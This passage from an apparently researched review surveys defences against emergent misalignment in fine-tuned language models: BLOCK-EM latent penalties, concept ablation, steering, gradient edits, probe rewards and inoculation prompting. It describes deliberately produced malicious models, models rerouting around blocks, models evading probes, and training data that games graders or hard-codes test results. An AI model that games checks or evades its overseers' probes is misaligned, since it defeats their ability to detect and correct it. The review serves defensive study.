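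## Experiments that block chosen features during fine-tuning

Blocking a feature helps only if that feature contributes to the trait, so most of the effort in these experiments goes into choosing what to block. The most detailed study is BLOCK-EM, in which Ustaomeroglu and Qu, at Carnegie Mellon University, apply a one-sided latent penalty to emergent misalignment. They first deliberately produce a broadly misaligned model by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on incorrect financial advice for one epoch (one pass through the data). They then compare this model with the original and look for the SAE latents behind the difference.

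### Choosing latents by causal tests

Ustaomeroglu and Qu's SAE reads the output of layer 20 of 32 and has about 131,000 latents. Testing them all by steering would require more than 11 million generated answers, even with one answer per prompt. Instead, they narrow down the latents in three stages. Each stage uses the same 44 prompts from Wang and colleagues, which invite misbehaviour such as deception.

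1. **Activation shift.** They run both models on the prompts and compute how much the average activation of each latent differs between them. They keep the 250 latents with the largest increases and the 250 with the largest decreases.
2. **Steering.** They add each latent's direction to the original model's activations, with the sign of its shift, and measure how much misalignment this induces. They then push the misaligned model the opposite way and measure how much misalignment this repairs. The push is the same size for every latent: 70% of the typical length of an activation for the first test and 40% for the second. The best 40 latents from each group go on to the next stage.
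3. **Ranking under a limit on incoherence.** For each remaining latent, they try a range of strengths and find the strongest push that leaves no more than 10% of the answers incoherent. They score the latent at that strength and keep the best 20.

If M is the share of misaligned answers, the score is

[M(original, steered) − M(original)] + [M(misaligned) − M(misaligned, steered)]

For the set used in their main results, they discarded latents that failed either test, then ranked the rest by the second bracket alone. They saw no meaningful difference between the two rules.

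Activation shifts alone are a poor way to identify features related to malice, because fine-tuning also changes many unrelated things. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) reports a similar comparison for four models and three harmful datasets. Only 7% to 27% of the SAE latents shifted. When the researchers classified the 200 latents at each end of their ranking, most concerned things such as conversation structure, prompt format or particular tokens.

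The two steering tests also check different things, because a latent could make any model misaligned without having played a part in what fine-tuning changed. Such a latent would pass the induction test but fail the repair test. The limit on incoherence guards against false repairs, since strong enough steering turns any model's output into nonsense, which the judges do not count as misaligned.

The sign of each latent's shift determines which direction the penalty opposes, so it applies only to changes towards misalignment. Because the training text is itself bad advice, the original model probably activates some of the chosen latents when processing it. Comparing against a frozen copy of that model accounts for this, but requires an extra forward pass at every step.

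### Results after one epoch

The training runs are small, each using 5,900 examples from a single domain and a rank-16 LoRA, with about 92 updates per epoch. To measure emergent misalignment, Ustaomeroglu and Qu use 29 prompts that they did not use to choose the latents. Two judge models rate each answer's misalignment from 1 to 5, and a 4 or 5 counts as misaligned. One of the two was also the only judge used to select the latents, which is a small weakness. For the in-domain task, the judges rate how incorrect the model's advice is on held-out questions from the training domain, so a high score means that the model has learned to give incorrect advice.

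Without the penalty, training on incorrect financial advice raised misalignment from 0% to 40%. A penalty strength of 1,000 reduced misalignment to 21% with almost no incoherence, and the model still gave about as much bad financial advice as it did without the penalty. A strength of 100,000 reduced misalignment to 2.8%, but 12% of the answers were incoherent.

Part of this problem comes from the layers after the penalty. The penalty acts on the activations at layer 20, so its gradient reaches only the weights up to that layer. Layers 21 to 32 train on the ordinary loss alone and can learn to work around the restriction. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu froze these later layers, misalignment fell from 38% to 3% and incoherence stayed near its starting level, even at a penalty strength of 50,000. The model learned the in-domain task as well as before. Dreyer and colleagues instead froze the layers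 before the penalty in their image classifiers.

The headline result comes from a transfer test. Ustaomeroglu and Qu took the 20 latents that they had found with financial advice and blocked them while training on six other domains: health, legal, career, educational and automotive advice, and code with security vulnerabilities. At a strength of 13,000, averaged over the six domains and two random seeds, they report these changes from training without the penalty:

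- emergent misalignment fell by 93%
- incoherent answers rose by 2.72 percentage points
- in-domain performance fell by 4.14% of its unpenalised level

This result is stronger than the one for financial advice alone, because the latents came from neither the training data nor the test prompts. Including vulnerable code is especially useful because its format is so unlike that of advice. In the reverse direction, latents found with health advice also worked for training on financial advice.

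Ustaomeroglu and Qu then repeated the procedure on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using a different SAE and a new set of latents for each. Misalignment again fell substantially in all six domains on average, with a moderate loss of in-domain performance. The method therefore doesn't depend on one SAE or one family of models, though no model in the study has more than 8 billion parameters.

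Ustaomeroglu and Qu also compared BLOCK-EM with four alternatives, varying each method's strength and averaging the results over the six domains. They report that BLOCK-EM removed more misalignment for the same loss of in-domain performance. Three of the alternatives act during training: inoculation prompting, preventative steering and the KL penalty that Kaczér and colleagues had tested. The fourth subtracts an unwanted direction from the activations when the finished model generates text. BLOCK-EM also uses much more information than the KL penalty, which needs only the original model. BLOCK-EM needs an SAE, a misaligned model and tens of thousands of steering tests. Ustaomeroglu and Qu have published their latent sets, so a developer who uses one of the same models can skip the search.

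### Which part of the method matters

Penalising any 20 latents restricts training somewhat, and that restriction alone might reduce misalignment. To test this, Ustaomeroglu and Qu penalised 20 latents chosen at random. Misalignment did not fall, so the effect depends on which latents the penalty covers.

The random control is easy to beat. If the proportions in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* hold for this SAE, only about one to five of 20 random latents would shift during fine-tuning, and penalising a latent that never shifts has no effect. Two other controls are more demanding. In one, Ustaomeroglu and Qu skipped the steering tests and penalised the 20 latents with the largest activation shifts. This reduced misalignment much less than the full procedure did, which is the best evidence that the steering tests are worth running. In the other, they kept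 the chosen latents but shuffled the signs, so that for some latents the penalty opposed the wrong direction of change. This also weakened the method considerably, as did penalising only the latents that increase or only those that decrease.

Misalignment also fell as the number of blocked latents grew from 1 to 20, with a sharp drop at around 13. Ustaomeroglu and Qu suspected that the three latents added just before the drop were responsible, but blocking those three alone had little effect. Emergent misalignment in this model therefore seems to depend on a group of features rather than any single one.

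In tests with 15 alternative sets of 20 to 100 latents, larger sets generally reduced misalignment further but also lowered in-domain performance more, and a strong penalty on a large set could destabilise training. One set of 42 latents appeared to reduce misalignment while improving in-domain performance. Ustaomeroglu and Qu call this their strongest result, but they report it inconsistently, giving the reduction in misalignment as 95%, 97% or about 98% and the gain in in-domain performance as 25% or 40%. The set also drew on a model trained on health advice, one of the six test domains, so some of the 42 latents may come from that model. The result with 20 latents is therefore safer to cite.

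Blocking at the last layer, with latents chosen there by the same procedure, worked much less well. The SAE for that layer came from the version of the model without chat training, and this mismatch may explain part of the difference.

### Misalignment returns with longer training

When Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained with BLOCK-EM for more than one epoch, misalignment gradually came back, even under strong penalties. After two epochs of training on financial advice with a penalty strength of 3,000, about 32% of the model's answers were misaligned, compared with 40% after one epoch without any penalty. The longer runs used a constant learning rate, so the two figures are not strictly comparable, but most of the protection had clearly gone.

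The penalty stayed near zero throughout, so the chosen latents remained suppressed even as misalignment returned by some other route. This is rerouting, as with the unidentified path in the worked example.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu consider three explanations:

- **Drift.** The model's internal representation may have changed so much that the latents no longer mean what they did.
- **A bypass after layer 20.** The later layers may have learned to produce misaligned answers from activations that look harmless at layer 20.
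- **Incomplete coverage.** Other directions at layer 20 may carry the same information as the blocked ones.

The evidence against drift is fairly limited. The SAE reconstructed the activations about as accurately at the end of training as at the start. This shows that it still describes the activations well as a whole, but an individual latent could have changed its role.

The evidence against the bypass is better, because misalignment returned even with layers 21 to 32 frozen. This is a little surprising, since freezing the same layers had improved the results after one epoch. Changes to the later layers apparently make evasion easier, but changes to the earlier layers are enough.

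Activation patching gives a more direct answer. It involves running two models on the same text and copying an internal activation from one into the other to see which behaviour comes with it. Ustaomeroglu and Qu copied activations from the original model into the one whose misalignment had returned. When they patched only the prompt tokens, patching earlier layers reduced misalignment more than patching later ones. Patching layer 20 alone, at every generated token, reduced misalignment to 0%, with no incoherent answers and only 2% refusals, even though layers 21 to 32 kept their new weights. So by layer 20, the misaligned model's activations already contain whatever leads to the misaligned answers.

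Patching replaces the entire activation, so it locates the signal's depth but not its direction. To find the direction, Ustaomeroglu and Qu repeated their search, comparing the original model with the one in which misalignment had returned. They found 20 latents at layer 20 that could still induce and repair misalignment, with an average score of 14 points, compared with 24 for the original set. The gap may be partly due to the second model being less misaligned to begin with, which left less to repair. Together, this evidence favours incomplete coverage, the explanation Ustaomeroglu and Qu prefer.

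If Ustaomeroglu and Qu are right, penalising a wider set of latents should protect the model for longer. They combined latents from both searches into a set of 100 and repeated the long training runs. Misalignment was lower than with the smaller set at every penalty strength and after every epoch, but the wider set only partly restored the protection. The new set was five times as large as the old one, and larger sets generally reduce misalignment more, so it is unclear how much the new latents themselves contributed. They suggest penalising several layers at once, or adapting the penalty's strength during training, but leave both to future work.

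### Concept ablation

In 2025, Casademunt and colleagues proposed concept ablation, which projects chosen directions out of the activations during training. In *Transplanting, Inverting, and Preventing a Misalignment Persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) write that these directions can come from principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data varies most, or from sparse autoencoder (SAE) latents. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues describe the directions as labelled concepts, so someone has to decide what a direction represents before removing it.

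According to Drake and Eberstadt, ablating directions from principal components during fine-tuning on insecure code reduced the resulting misalignment roughly tenfold in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct and about sixfold in Mistral-Small-24B-Instruct. Both figures are for models with the ablation switched off, as a developer would deploy them.

Concept ablation's tenfold (90%) reduction and BLOCK-EM's 93% reduction started from very different rates of misalignment. When Drake and Eberstadt repeated the original insecure-code recipe on the same Qwen model, 6.6% of its coherent answers were misaligned, so a tenfold reduction removes about six percentage points. BLOCK-EM's financial runs started at 40%. On the other hand, the concept ablation experiments used models three to four times as large as the largest in the BLOCK-EM study, and insecure code is the dataset that first revealed emergent misalignment.

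In both methods, researchers use interpretability tools to list features before the protected training run, then keep the model from learning the unwanted trait through those features. Both methods depend on the list being complete.

An independent test of concept ablation suggests that its lists can be incomplete too. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) studies a different problem. Fine-tuning on one subject changes a model's activations even on unrelated text, and an investigator can use those changes to guess what the training data were about. The researchers trained three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters on synthetic documents containing false facts, such as wrong advice on baking cakes. They measured the average change in activations at each of the first five tokens of a text, then trained again while projecting the five resulting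 directions out of the activations at the middle layer.

Projecting out the directions at one layer made the marks only modestly weaker, even though the directions came from the marks that the researchers wanted to prevent, which should have made this a favourable case. An AI agent that tried to work out the purpose of the training from the activations did worse in only one of the three models. The experiment did not measure emergent misalignment, and a false fact may spread through a model quite differently from a trait.

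Drake and Eberstadt propose that removing a malicious persona direction works when the persona is a convenient shortcut for a covert task, such as writing insecure code without comment, because the model must then learn the task itself. When the training answers are openly harmful, as with bad medical advice, they think the persona is part of a more distributed solution and removing it can backfire. Their evidence is the experiment that Nadaf cites, in which steering away from the persona roughly doubled misalignment in models trained on bad medical advice. They report that the effect held in three training seeds.

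BLOCK-EM worked on several kinds of bad advice, which counts against such a general rule. The results may differ because steering with a negative strength subtracts from the activations, and the model compensates by producing more of the trait. A one-sided penalty subtracts nothing, so the model doesn't have to compensate. Drake and Eberstadt also trained all of the model's weights in that experiment, while Ustaomeroglu and Qu used LoRA.

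### Choosing features without a misaligned model

BLOCK-EM requires a model that already has the unwanted trait. Researchers can easily produce one for emergent misalignment, because they have datasets that reliably cause it and prompts that reveal it. This is harder for a trait that nobody has yet observed. A company that fine-tunes a model on its customer records does not know which trait to look for and has no misaligned model from which to choose latents. The BLOCK-EM experiments do not cover this situation. They show that latents from one harmful dataset work on other harmful datasets, all of which teach a model to give bad answers.

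Transfer has limits even within emergent misalignment. The insecure-code direction failed on medical advice, although Li and colleagues did reduce misalignment in the medical model by removing that model's own direction. Differences between the experiments could explain why financial latents nevertheless worked on vulnerable code. Ustaomeroglu and Qu went from advice to code rather than from code to advice, and they penalised 20 latents during training, whereas Li and colleagues removed a single direction from a model that was already misaligned. Testing latents chosen from a code-trained model on advice would help explain the different results, but the BLOCK-EM experiments do not include this test.

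Researchers can instead take the features from the original model before any harmful training, as Nadaf did with the persona subspace. Projecting that subspace out throughout fine-tuning on bad advice reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0.0%. Projecting out a random subspace of the same size at the same layers gave a rate of 27.5%. So researchers can choose effective features without a misaligned model, though they still have to name the trait and write prompts for it.

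The random control has a weakness here too. Four random directions out of 5,120 contain less than 0.1% of an activation's squared length on average, and the persona subspace may contain far more, so removing it could disturb the model more, whatever its directions represent. Nadaf acknowledges that the control does not match the two subspaces on squared length. The persona subspace also overlapped considerably with a direction that represents the model's role as an assistant. Damage to that direction does not explain the result, because misalignment still fell to 0.0% when Nadaf left it out of the projection.

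Performance on the training task dropped much more than with BLOCK-EM. The model's score for giving bad advice in the training domain fell from 0.902 to 0.000. Nadaf points out that this score comes from the same alignment ratings as the main result, so anything that improves all the answers automatically lowers it. A model trained on harmless data under the same projection learned its task fully, but Nadaf does not treat this as independent evidence that the projection leaves ordinary learning intact.

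The difference in side effects could come from which features the two experiments block or from how they block them. Steering tests may select latents that matter for broad misalignment and omit those the model needs to give bad advice in one domain, while a persona subspace includes recklessness of every kind. Nadaf's projection also removes all activity along the chosen directions at three layers, including activity already present in the original model, whereas BLOCK-EM only discourages increases at one layer. Applying BLOCK-EM's penalty to features found by Nadaf's method would help distinguish between the two explanations.

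## Experiments that measure or change the gradient

The blocking experiments compare finished models, but Grant and colleagues measured, before training, how strongly the data push a model towards a trait. They then edited that push to test whether it causes the trait. Most of their work concerns malice, which they call "evil", in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They trained the model with LoRA for three epochs on 4,681 openly malicious answers. These answers display the trait that the tests measure, so no model can fit them without producing some kind of malice, whereas a model trained on insecure code could learn only the narrow task.

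### How strongly the data push towards a trait

For a token t at a given layer, the measure is

Cₜ = cos( −∂L/∂hₜ , v )

where v is the malice vector and −∂L/∂hₜ is the direction in which gradient descent would move the activation. A positive value means that the training signal amplifies the trait, and a negative value means that it attenuates it. Grant and colleagues averaged the cosine over all tokens after the prompt.

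The average across 200 malicious training examples at layer 20 was 0.0122 without a defence. Adding the malice vector at strength 2 changed it to −0.0214. Prompts that asked for malice, as in inoculation prompting, reduced it to 0.0023, while with neutral prompts it was 0.0145.

These numbers are small, but they are informative because averaging over thousands of tokens cancels random deviations and leaves any systematic push. For a single token, a value this small would mean nothing, since two random directions in the model's 3,584-dimensional activation space typically have a cosine of about ±0.017. As expected, the average along a random direction was close to zero.

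Adding any vector shifts the gradient against that vector to some degree. When Grant and colleagues added a random vector as long as the malice vector, the gradient shifted against it even more strongly than it had against the malice vector. But the data had not been pushing the model along the random direction, so there was no push to reverse. The model still acquired 98% as much malice as an undefended one.

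Weight updates don't necessarily move activations along the descent direction, so Grant and colleagues measured how activations moved after one plain gradient step on all the weights, taken separately for each of 100 examples. The movement resembled the descent direction but didn't match it. Steering during the step turned the movement away from malice in 88% of the examples at layer 16 and in all of them at layers 20 and 24. Inoculation prompts did so in 67%, 93% and 93% of the examples at the same layers. The cosine is therefore an imperfect guide to what one step does, but it gives the correct sign for the defence's effect at the layers that matter here.

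After three epochs, the undefended model had a malice score of 91.7 out of 100. Preventative steering kept the score to 33.3 and inoculation prompting, with one of three prompts drawn at random for each example, to 31.6. With no vector or prompt present, the undefended model's activations had moved 5.7 units towards malice relative to the original model's. The inoculated model's had moved 2.2 units towards malice and the steered model's 7.0 units away from it, despite the two models' similar scores.

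The same difference appears in behaviour when the starting model is already malicious. Steering during further training on the same data lowered the model's maliciousness score by 61 points relative to undefended training, while inoculation prompting changed it by less than one point. With a single fixed prompt and a milder starting model, inoculation prompting lowered the score by about 5 points, compared with 28 for steering.

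The push also changes during training. In the undefended run, the cosine falls from 0.0122 to slightly below zero as the model acquires the trait. In the steered run, it shrinks in size from −0.0226 to −0.0040 when measured with the vector present. Without the vector, the same trained weights give a cosine of 0.0308, more than twice the original model's value. The steered model has adapted to the vector, so if someone later fine-tuned it on similar data without steering, a larger share of the gradient would point towards malice than it did for the original model. The protection may therefore not last through a second round of training.

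Only a small part of the change that steering makes to the gradient lies along the trait direction. Grant and colleagues subtracted the undefended gradient from the steered one for each example and looked for the directions that explain most of the differences. One direction accounted for 65% of the differences' squared length, but its cosine with the malice vector was only 0.25. By their calculation, no more than about 8% of the total change lies along the malice vector.

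### Editing the push

Grant and colleagues tested for causation by training models for one epoch with each of their three edits to the activation gradient's component along the malice vector. The attenuated edit turns this component against the trait, the amplified edit turns it towards the trait, and the neutralised edit removes it. The table gives the resulting malice scores.

| Training data | Defence | Gradient unedited | Attenuated | Amplified | Neutralised |
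|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | None | 90.0 | 0.5 | 96.1 | 89.6 |
| Malicious | Preventative steering | 23.6 | 0.4 | 91.5 | 43.2 |
| Malicious | Inoculation prompting | 1.2 | 0.1 | 90.7 | 1.1 |
| Harmless | None | 0.0 | 0.0 | 97.7 | 0.0 |

The same edits along a random direction left the undefended score between 90 and 92, so the effects depend on the malice vector. In the last row, training on harmless answers produced an almost maximally malicious model when every token's gradient had a forced component towards malice. That model was badly damaged, however, with a coherence score of 47.5 out of 100. On malicious data, amplifying the component lowered coherence from 89.4 to 31.0, while attenuating it lowered coherence only to 81.8.

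The important result for gradient projection is that removing the gradient's component along the malice vector at every layer and every token did not change how malicious the model became. Updates may still have moved activations along that vector, since the weights mix directions, or the model may have learned to produce malicious answers through other directions, which the projection did not remove. The malice scores alone are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

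Attenuating almost eliminated malice, while neutralising, which differs only in also removing any component against the trait, had no effect. The rest of the gradient appears to be enough to teach malice without this component, and it appears that only active pressure in the opposite direction can outweigh it. Preventative steering supplies such pressure but also works in some other way, since it still lowered the malice score by 46 points, about 70% of its normal effect, when the component was neutralised. Inoculation prompting did not depend on the component at all, so its near-zero cosine does not explain how it prevents malice.

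Attenuation's apparent success as a standalone defence does not last under longer training. Over three epochs, the loss fell to 2.03 and then climbed to 7.61, and the model ended up producing strings of disconnected function words, with a coherence score of 0. At layer 20, the activations' average position along the malice vector went from −23 to −860. Under ordinary steering, it moved to about −30 and stayed there.

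Grant and colleagues attribute this incoherence to the lack of an opposing push. In ordinary training, some tokens push the activations one way along the vector and others push them the opposite way, and the push weakens as the model fits the data. The edit gives every token's component the same sign at every step, regardless of the loss, so the small displacements add up without limit. Steering at extreme strengths, from 100 to 5,000, led to the same incoherence. The scores in the table come from runs that stopped before this breakdown, so Grant and colleagues use them only as evidence that the sign of the component matters.

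### Why steering can work while raising the loss

The usual account of both defences is that the vector or the prompt "explains away" the trait in the training answers. If so, those answers should be easier to predict when the vector or prompt is present. Grant and colleagues measured the mean loss per answer token before any training, in nats (units of the natural logarithm). The loss was 3.70 without a defence. The inoculation prompts lowered it to 3.36, consistent with this account, but the malice vector at strength 2 raised it to 3.97, about as much as a random vector of the same length did.

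Weaker steering lowers the loss, which reaches its minimum at a strength of 0.75 and rises back above its level without steering somewhere beyond a strength of 1. The defence keeps improving as steering gets stronger, with malice scores after training of 63 at strength 1, 33 at strength 2 and 3 at strength 9. "Explaining away" can therefore describe only weak steering, which protects least.

The formula for dL/dα, the slope of the loss with respect to steering strength, connects the loss to the gradient measurements. The slope is zero where the loss is lowest, so the total push along v must change from amplifying to attenuating at that same steering strength.

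The cosine follows this rule only approximately because it weights all tokens equally, however long their gradients are, and leaves out the prompt. It changed sign at a steering strength between 0.5 and 0.75, just below the loss minimum. Grant and colleagues found that the sign change and the loss minimum were at most 0.41 apart in steering strength on 44 curves with different vectors, data and prompts. Adding an inoculation prompt moved the loss minimum down to a strength of 0.25, apparently because the prompt supplied much of what the vector would otherwise have contributed.

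Past the minimum, the vector overshoots, as steering with s = 2 did in the worked example, and training moves the model away from the trait. A higher loss alone doesn't protect the model, since the random vector raised the loss just as much and gave almost no protection. Protection depends on whether correcting the error moves the model away from the trait.

### Predicting a defence before training

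Computing the cosine takes only one forward and one backward pass over a few hundred examples. If it could predict whether a trait vector will protect a model, developers could discard unsuitable vectors without training a model.

Its best test used the vector for one trait while training on data for another. On sycophantic data, the malice vector at a high strength (5) made the gradient push against both sycophancy and malice. On malicious data, the sycophancy vector at the same strength failed to reverse the push towards malice, and the cosine was 0.007. Both predictions held in training. The malice vector lowered sycophancy from 94 to 59, while the sycophancy vector lowered malice only from 92 to 81.

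A second success came on Qwen3-4B, which Grant and colleagues had not used to develop the measure. Here they used a slightly different version of the cosine, which averages the gradients before comparing them with the vector. For pirate speech, steering at strength 3 turned an amplifying gradient into an attenuating one, and the trait score after training fell from 95 to 2.5. For hallucination, the habit of inventing facts, the gradient was already attenuating without a defence at all five layers they tried. Steering therefore had no amplifying gradient to reverse, and the trained model scored 98.5 with it and 99.2 without it. Inoculation prompting, a different defence, still reduced hallucination to 56.

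Other settings fit less well. The table gives the cosine before training and the trait score afterwards for a selection of them.

| Trait and model | Steering strength | Cosine, no defence | Cosine, steered | Score, no defence | Score, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malice, Qwen2.5-7B | 2 | 0.0122 | −0.0214 | 92 | 33 |
| Pirate speech, Qwen2.5-7B | 2 | 0.0233 | −0.0517 | 88 | 0 |
| Sycophancy, Qwen2.5-7B | 2 | −0.0013 | −0.0233 | 94 | 37 |
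| Answering in Spanish, Qwen2.5-7B | 2 | 0.0011 | 0.0015 | 79 | 0 |
| Hallucination, Qwen2.5-7B | 9 | 0.0090 | −0.0436 | 99 | 86 |
| Malice, Llama-3.1-8B | 6 | 0.0034 | −0.0646 | 91 | 56 |

The clearest failure is hallucination in Qwen2.5-7B, where steering reversed the gradient to about twice the negative value seen for malice, yet the model learned to invent facts almost as readily as before. The Spanish result is the opposite error, because steering was a complete defence even though the gradient did not change sign. Grant and colleagues can partly explain this. The loss along the Spanish vector has an irregular shape, and strength 2 falls in a narrow range where the loss briefly stops rising. At strengths 1.5 and 3, the cosine is clearly negative. Measuring at several strengths would have avoided the mistake.

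The sycophancy result does not fit well with the explanation offered for Qwen3-4B, because steering worked even though the sycophancy gradient was also slightly attenuating beforehand. The size of the change in the cosine also does not predict how well a defence will work. On Llama-3.1-8B, steering moved the cosine seven times as far as an inoculation prompt did, but steering reduced malice only to 56, while the prompt reduced it to 0.9.

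A measurement at the first step also misses effects that build up over many steps. Sycophancy averaged 5.6 with a single fixed inoculation prompt but reached 41 when prompts were drawn at random from a set of three, although the cosines were in the same range. Grant and colleagues suspect that using a consistent prompt has an effect over the course of training that the average gradient cannot show. The sign of the cosine is a reasonable basis for choosing between vectors, but the model still needs to be tested after training.

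### Does training find a way around a projected gradient?

Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, an essay from the interpretability company where Grant works, rejects gradient projection on principle. Its example is a model that trains on arithmetic solutions written in pirate speech and learns both the arithmetic and the speech. To see what such a text teaches, the essay splits the gradient into SAE latents. Each latent gets a score,

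meanₜ [ zᵢₜ (dᵢ · ∂L/∂hₜ) ]

which is large when the latent is active and the loss is sensitive to its direction. The scores pick out latents for pirate speech, along with incidental ones such as sentences that begin with "So".

Goodfire claims that projecting the pirate directions out of the gradient fails because the model learns another way to produce the behavior in the training data. It concludes more generally that a method should not work against gradient descent. The essay gives no measurements to support the claim, so evidence for it has to come from other sources.

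The neutralising experiment is the closest available test, and it supports the view that removing one direction from the gradient does not stop the model from acquiring the trait. It is less clear that the model learned the trait by a new route, because malice was fully present after one epoch and the edit may never have blocked the original route. Nadaf's projection of weight gradients also had almost no effect on broad misalignment. BLOCK-EM, which uses a penalty instead of a projection, provides better evidence of rerouting, because misalignment returned during longer training while the penalised latents stayed suppressed.

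However, Goodfire's claim applies only when the data require the model to learn the concept, as openly malicious answers and solutions written in pirate speech do. Insecure code does not obviously require this. A model trained on it that gets around the projection may learn the narrow solution, which is what the developers want. GRASP relies on this possibility, and the malice experiments cannot rule it out because their data offered no narrow solution.

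Gradient routing, an older technique that Cloud and colleagues proposed in 2024, avoids the conflict by controlling where a model learns something. Developers mask gradients so that selected examples train only selected parts of the network. The model can still learn the trait, but in a known location. Goodfire names gradient routing as one of its inspirations, along with preventative steering and concept ablation.

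*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that harmless fine-tuning can damage a model's safety training even if its updates start at right angles to the few directions among the weights that matter for safety. According to the paper, the curvature of the fine-tuning loss gradually bends the path of training towards those directions. This also casts doubt on the common reassurance that unrelated updates should lie at right angles to them.

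A short calculation shows how slowly such damage would begin. Suppose that the weights do not move towards the sensitive directions at first but accelerate towards them at a constant rate a. After time t they have moved at²/2. If the damage is half the sharpness κ times the square of this distance, it comes to

κa²t⁴ / 8

which has the same form as the paper's main result, that the loss of alignment grows with the fourth power of training time. Twice as much training would do 16 times the damage, and a short test run could easily miss the problem.

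This is a limited objection to projection, because the calculation concerns updates that are only initially at right angles to the sensitive directions. If a method removes the component along a fixed set of weight directions at every step, plain gradient descent cannot move the weights along them, however curved the loss. Projection can still fail if the sensitive directions change during training or if the method misses some of them. The calculation also concerns the loss of safety training, which is a different process from acquiring a trait.

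*When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) finds that alignment training makes a model's safety behaviour less sensitive to small changes in the weights, whereas *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* places alignment in sharply curved subspaces. The two papers may be measuring different kinds of sharpness, so they do not necessarily contradict each other. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, harmless fine-tuning after alignment concentrates the sensitivity in late layers, where it disrupts the step from recognising a harmful request to refusing it. The paper also reports that safety broke down to a comparable degree without outlier examples whose gradients conflict with safety, so filtering out such conflicts would probably not have been enough to prevent this.

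### Changing the objective instead

Goodfire's alternative is to change what training rewards and let the optimiser find a solution. To reduce hallucination, it trains a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's activations, to detect invented facts. It then uses the probe's output as a reward in reinforcement learning, in which a model generates answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. The probe reads the activations of a frozen copy of the model, so the model in training cannot earn reward by disguising its own activations. It has to write text that produces different activations in the copy. Goodfire reports that this kept working over billions of tokens of training and that the probe could still detect hallucination in the trained model.

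Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, tested a related idea in preference training. There the data consist of pairs of answers, one marked as chosen and one as rejected, and the model learns to favour the chosen ones. Bhalla and colleagues treat the reward behind these choices as a sum of contributions from separate concepts. If r is the reward for an answer and s measures how strongly the answer expresses an unwanted concept, for example by its projection on a trait direction, they replace the reward with

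r′ = r − λs

where λ sets the strength. An answer then gains nothing from being, say, more flattering. They call this reward shaping and present steering, inoculation prompting and data filtering as other ways of achieving the same thing.

In a controlled test, researchers planted five traits, including cheerfulness and a habit of mentioning goblins, in 5% of the training data for Llama-3.1-8B. All four methods tested substantially reduced the traits, although filtering out individual tokens worked less well for traits that affect a whole answer. Steering during training can therefore work, even though it intervenes at a fixed place inside the model.

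A harder test used Dolci, a public preference dataset that weakened models' refusal of harmful requests. Bhalla and colleagues tried to strengthen refusal in four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Only reward shaping strengthened refusal fairly consistently without also making the models refuse harmless requests. The researchers left inoculation prompting out of the results because it gave no consistent improvement.

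Bhalla and colleagues first applied steering to the chosen answers to amplify refusal, although the data trained the model to comply. After training, the refusal direction was less effective at making the model refuse. They then steered towards refusal on the rejected answers, so that the vector accounted for the refusals that the data penalised. This worked better and kept the direction more usable. They conclude that training gives a model an incentive to work around an intervention at a fixed layer, while a change to the reward leaves open how the model satisfies it.

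That supports Goodfire's rule as a rule of thumb, but none of these experiments projects a gradient. Another limit applies to reward shaping as much as to steering. Bhalla and colleagues targeted four unwanted behaviours that models learn from Dolci in particular contexts, such as flattery in answers about physics, and only one fell by a statistically reliable amount, even with the best method for each. Filtering data does not oppose the gradient, but when they filtered out examples of questionable fan fiction, the model still became more inclined to write it, perhaps because it learned from related examples.

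Another objection applies to any use of interpretability tools in training. If developers train a model against a probe, the model may learn to evade the probe while keeping the behaviour. The developers then have an unsafe model and a probe that no longer detects the problem. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has discussed keeping interpretability as an independent test of finished models. A tool that was used in training can no longer provide an independent test.

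Goodfire accepts that simple versions of probe training fail in this way and offers the frozen copy as a remedy, based on its own results for hallucination. For independent testing, it suggests training with one set of techniques and testing with another. This works only if the two sets do not fail together, which is doubtful for trait directions and SAE latents because both describe directions in the same residual stream. In the refusal experiment, Bhalla and colleagues computed a new direction from the steered model after training, and it had also lost some of its effect, though less than the original.

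## Comparisons of several methods on the same tasks

Three studies have compared several methods on the same tasks. Each also includes methods that change only the prompts or training examples, not the activations or gradients. These methods require few resources, and customers can use them even without access to the internals of the model they are fine-tuning.

### Inoculation prompting

Two groups proposed inoculation prompting at about the same time. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) start every training example with a system prompt (a standing instruction that the model reads before the user's message) that asks for the unwanted trait. They fine-tune as usual, then test the model without the prompt.

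In the simplest experiment, GPT-4.1 was fine-tuned on solutions to maths problems written in Spanish and in capital letters. When trained without an added prompt, the model also answered unrelated questions in Spanish and in capitals. When trained with the prompt "You always speak in Spanish", it answered them in English but often still in capitals. A prompt about capitals had the opposite effect. The Spanish prompt also weakened the habit of writing in capitals, although this side effect did not appear in Qwen2.5-7B.

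Tan and colleagues then studied emergent misalignment from three datasets: insecure code, answers that exploit flaws in how a task is graded, and unpopular aesthetic preferences. A single prompt telling the model it was a malicious, evil assistant greatly reduced broad misalignment in all three cases. The models still learned the narrow behaviour in the data.

The prompt has to describe what is wrong with the data. For insecure code, telling the model that its code often contains subtle errors worked well, while a nearly identical prompt with no mention of errors did not. Tan and colleagues think that a prompt that fits the data makes the training answers less surprising to the model, so training changes the weights less. They tested this by first teaching Qwen2.5-7B that a character called Bob speaks Spanish. After that, "You are Bob" worked about as well as an explicit request for Spanish.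 The same test with a character called Alice, who writes in capitals, showed a weaker effect, so the evidence for the explanation is mixed.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, tested the technique on four other problems: code that passes only the visible test, a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews, sycophancy in maths and toxic replies from Reddit. It reduced the unwanted behaviour in each case, mostly with little loss of the wanted skill. In the coding experiment, every training solution hard-coded the expected result, but with two of the four prompts the model still solved more problems correctly after training than before.

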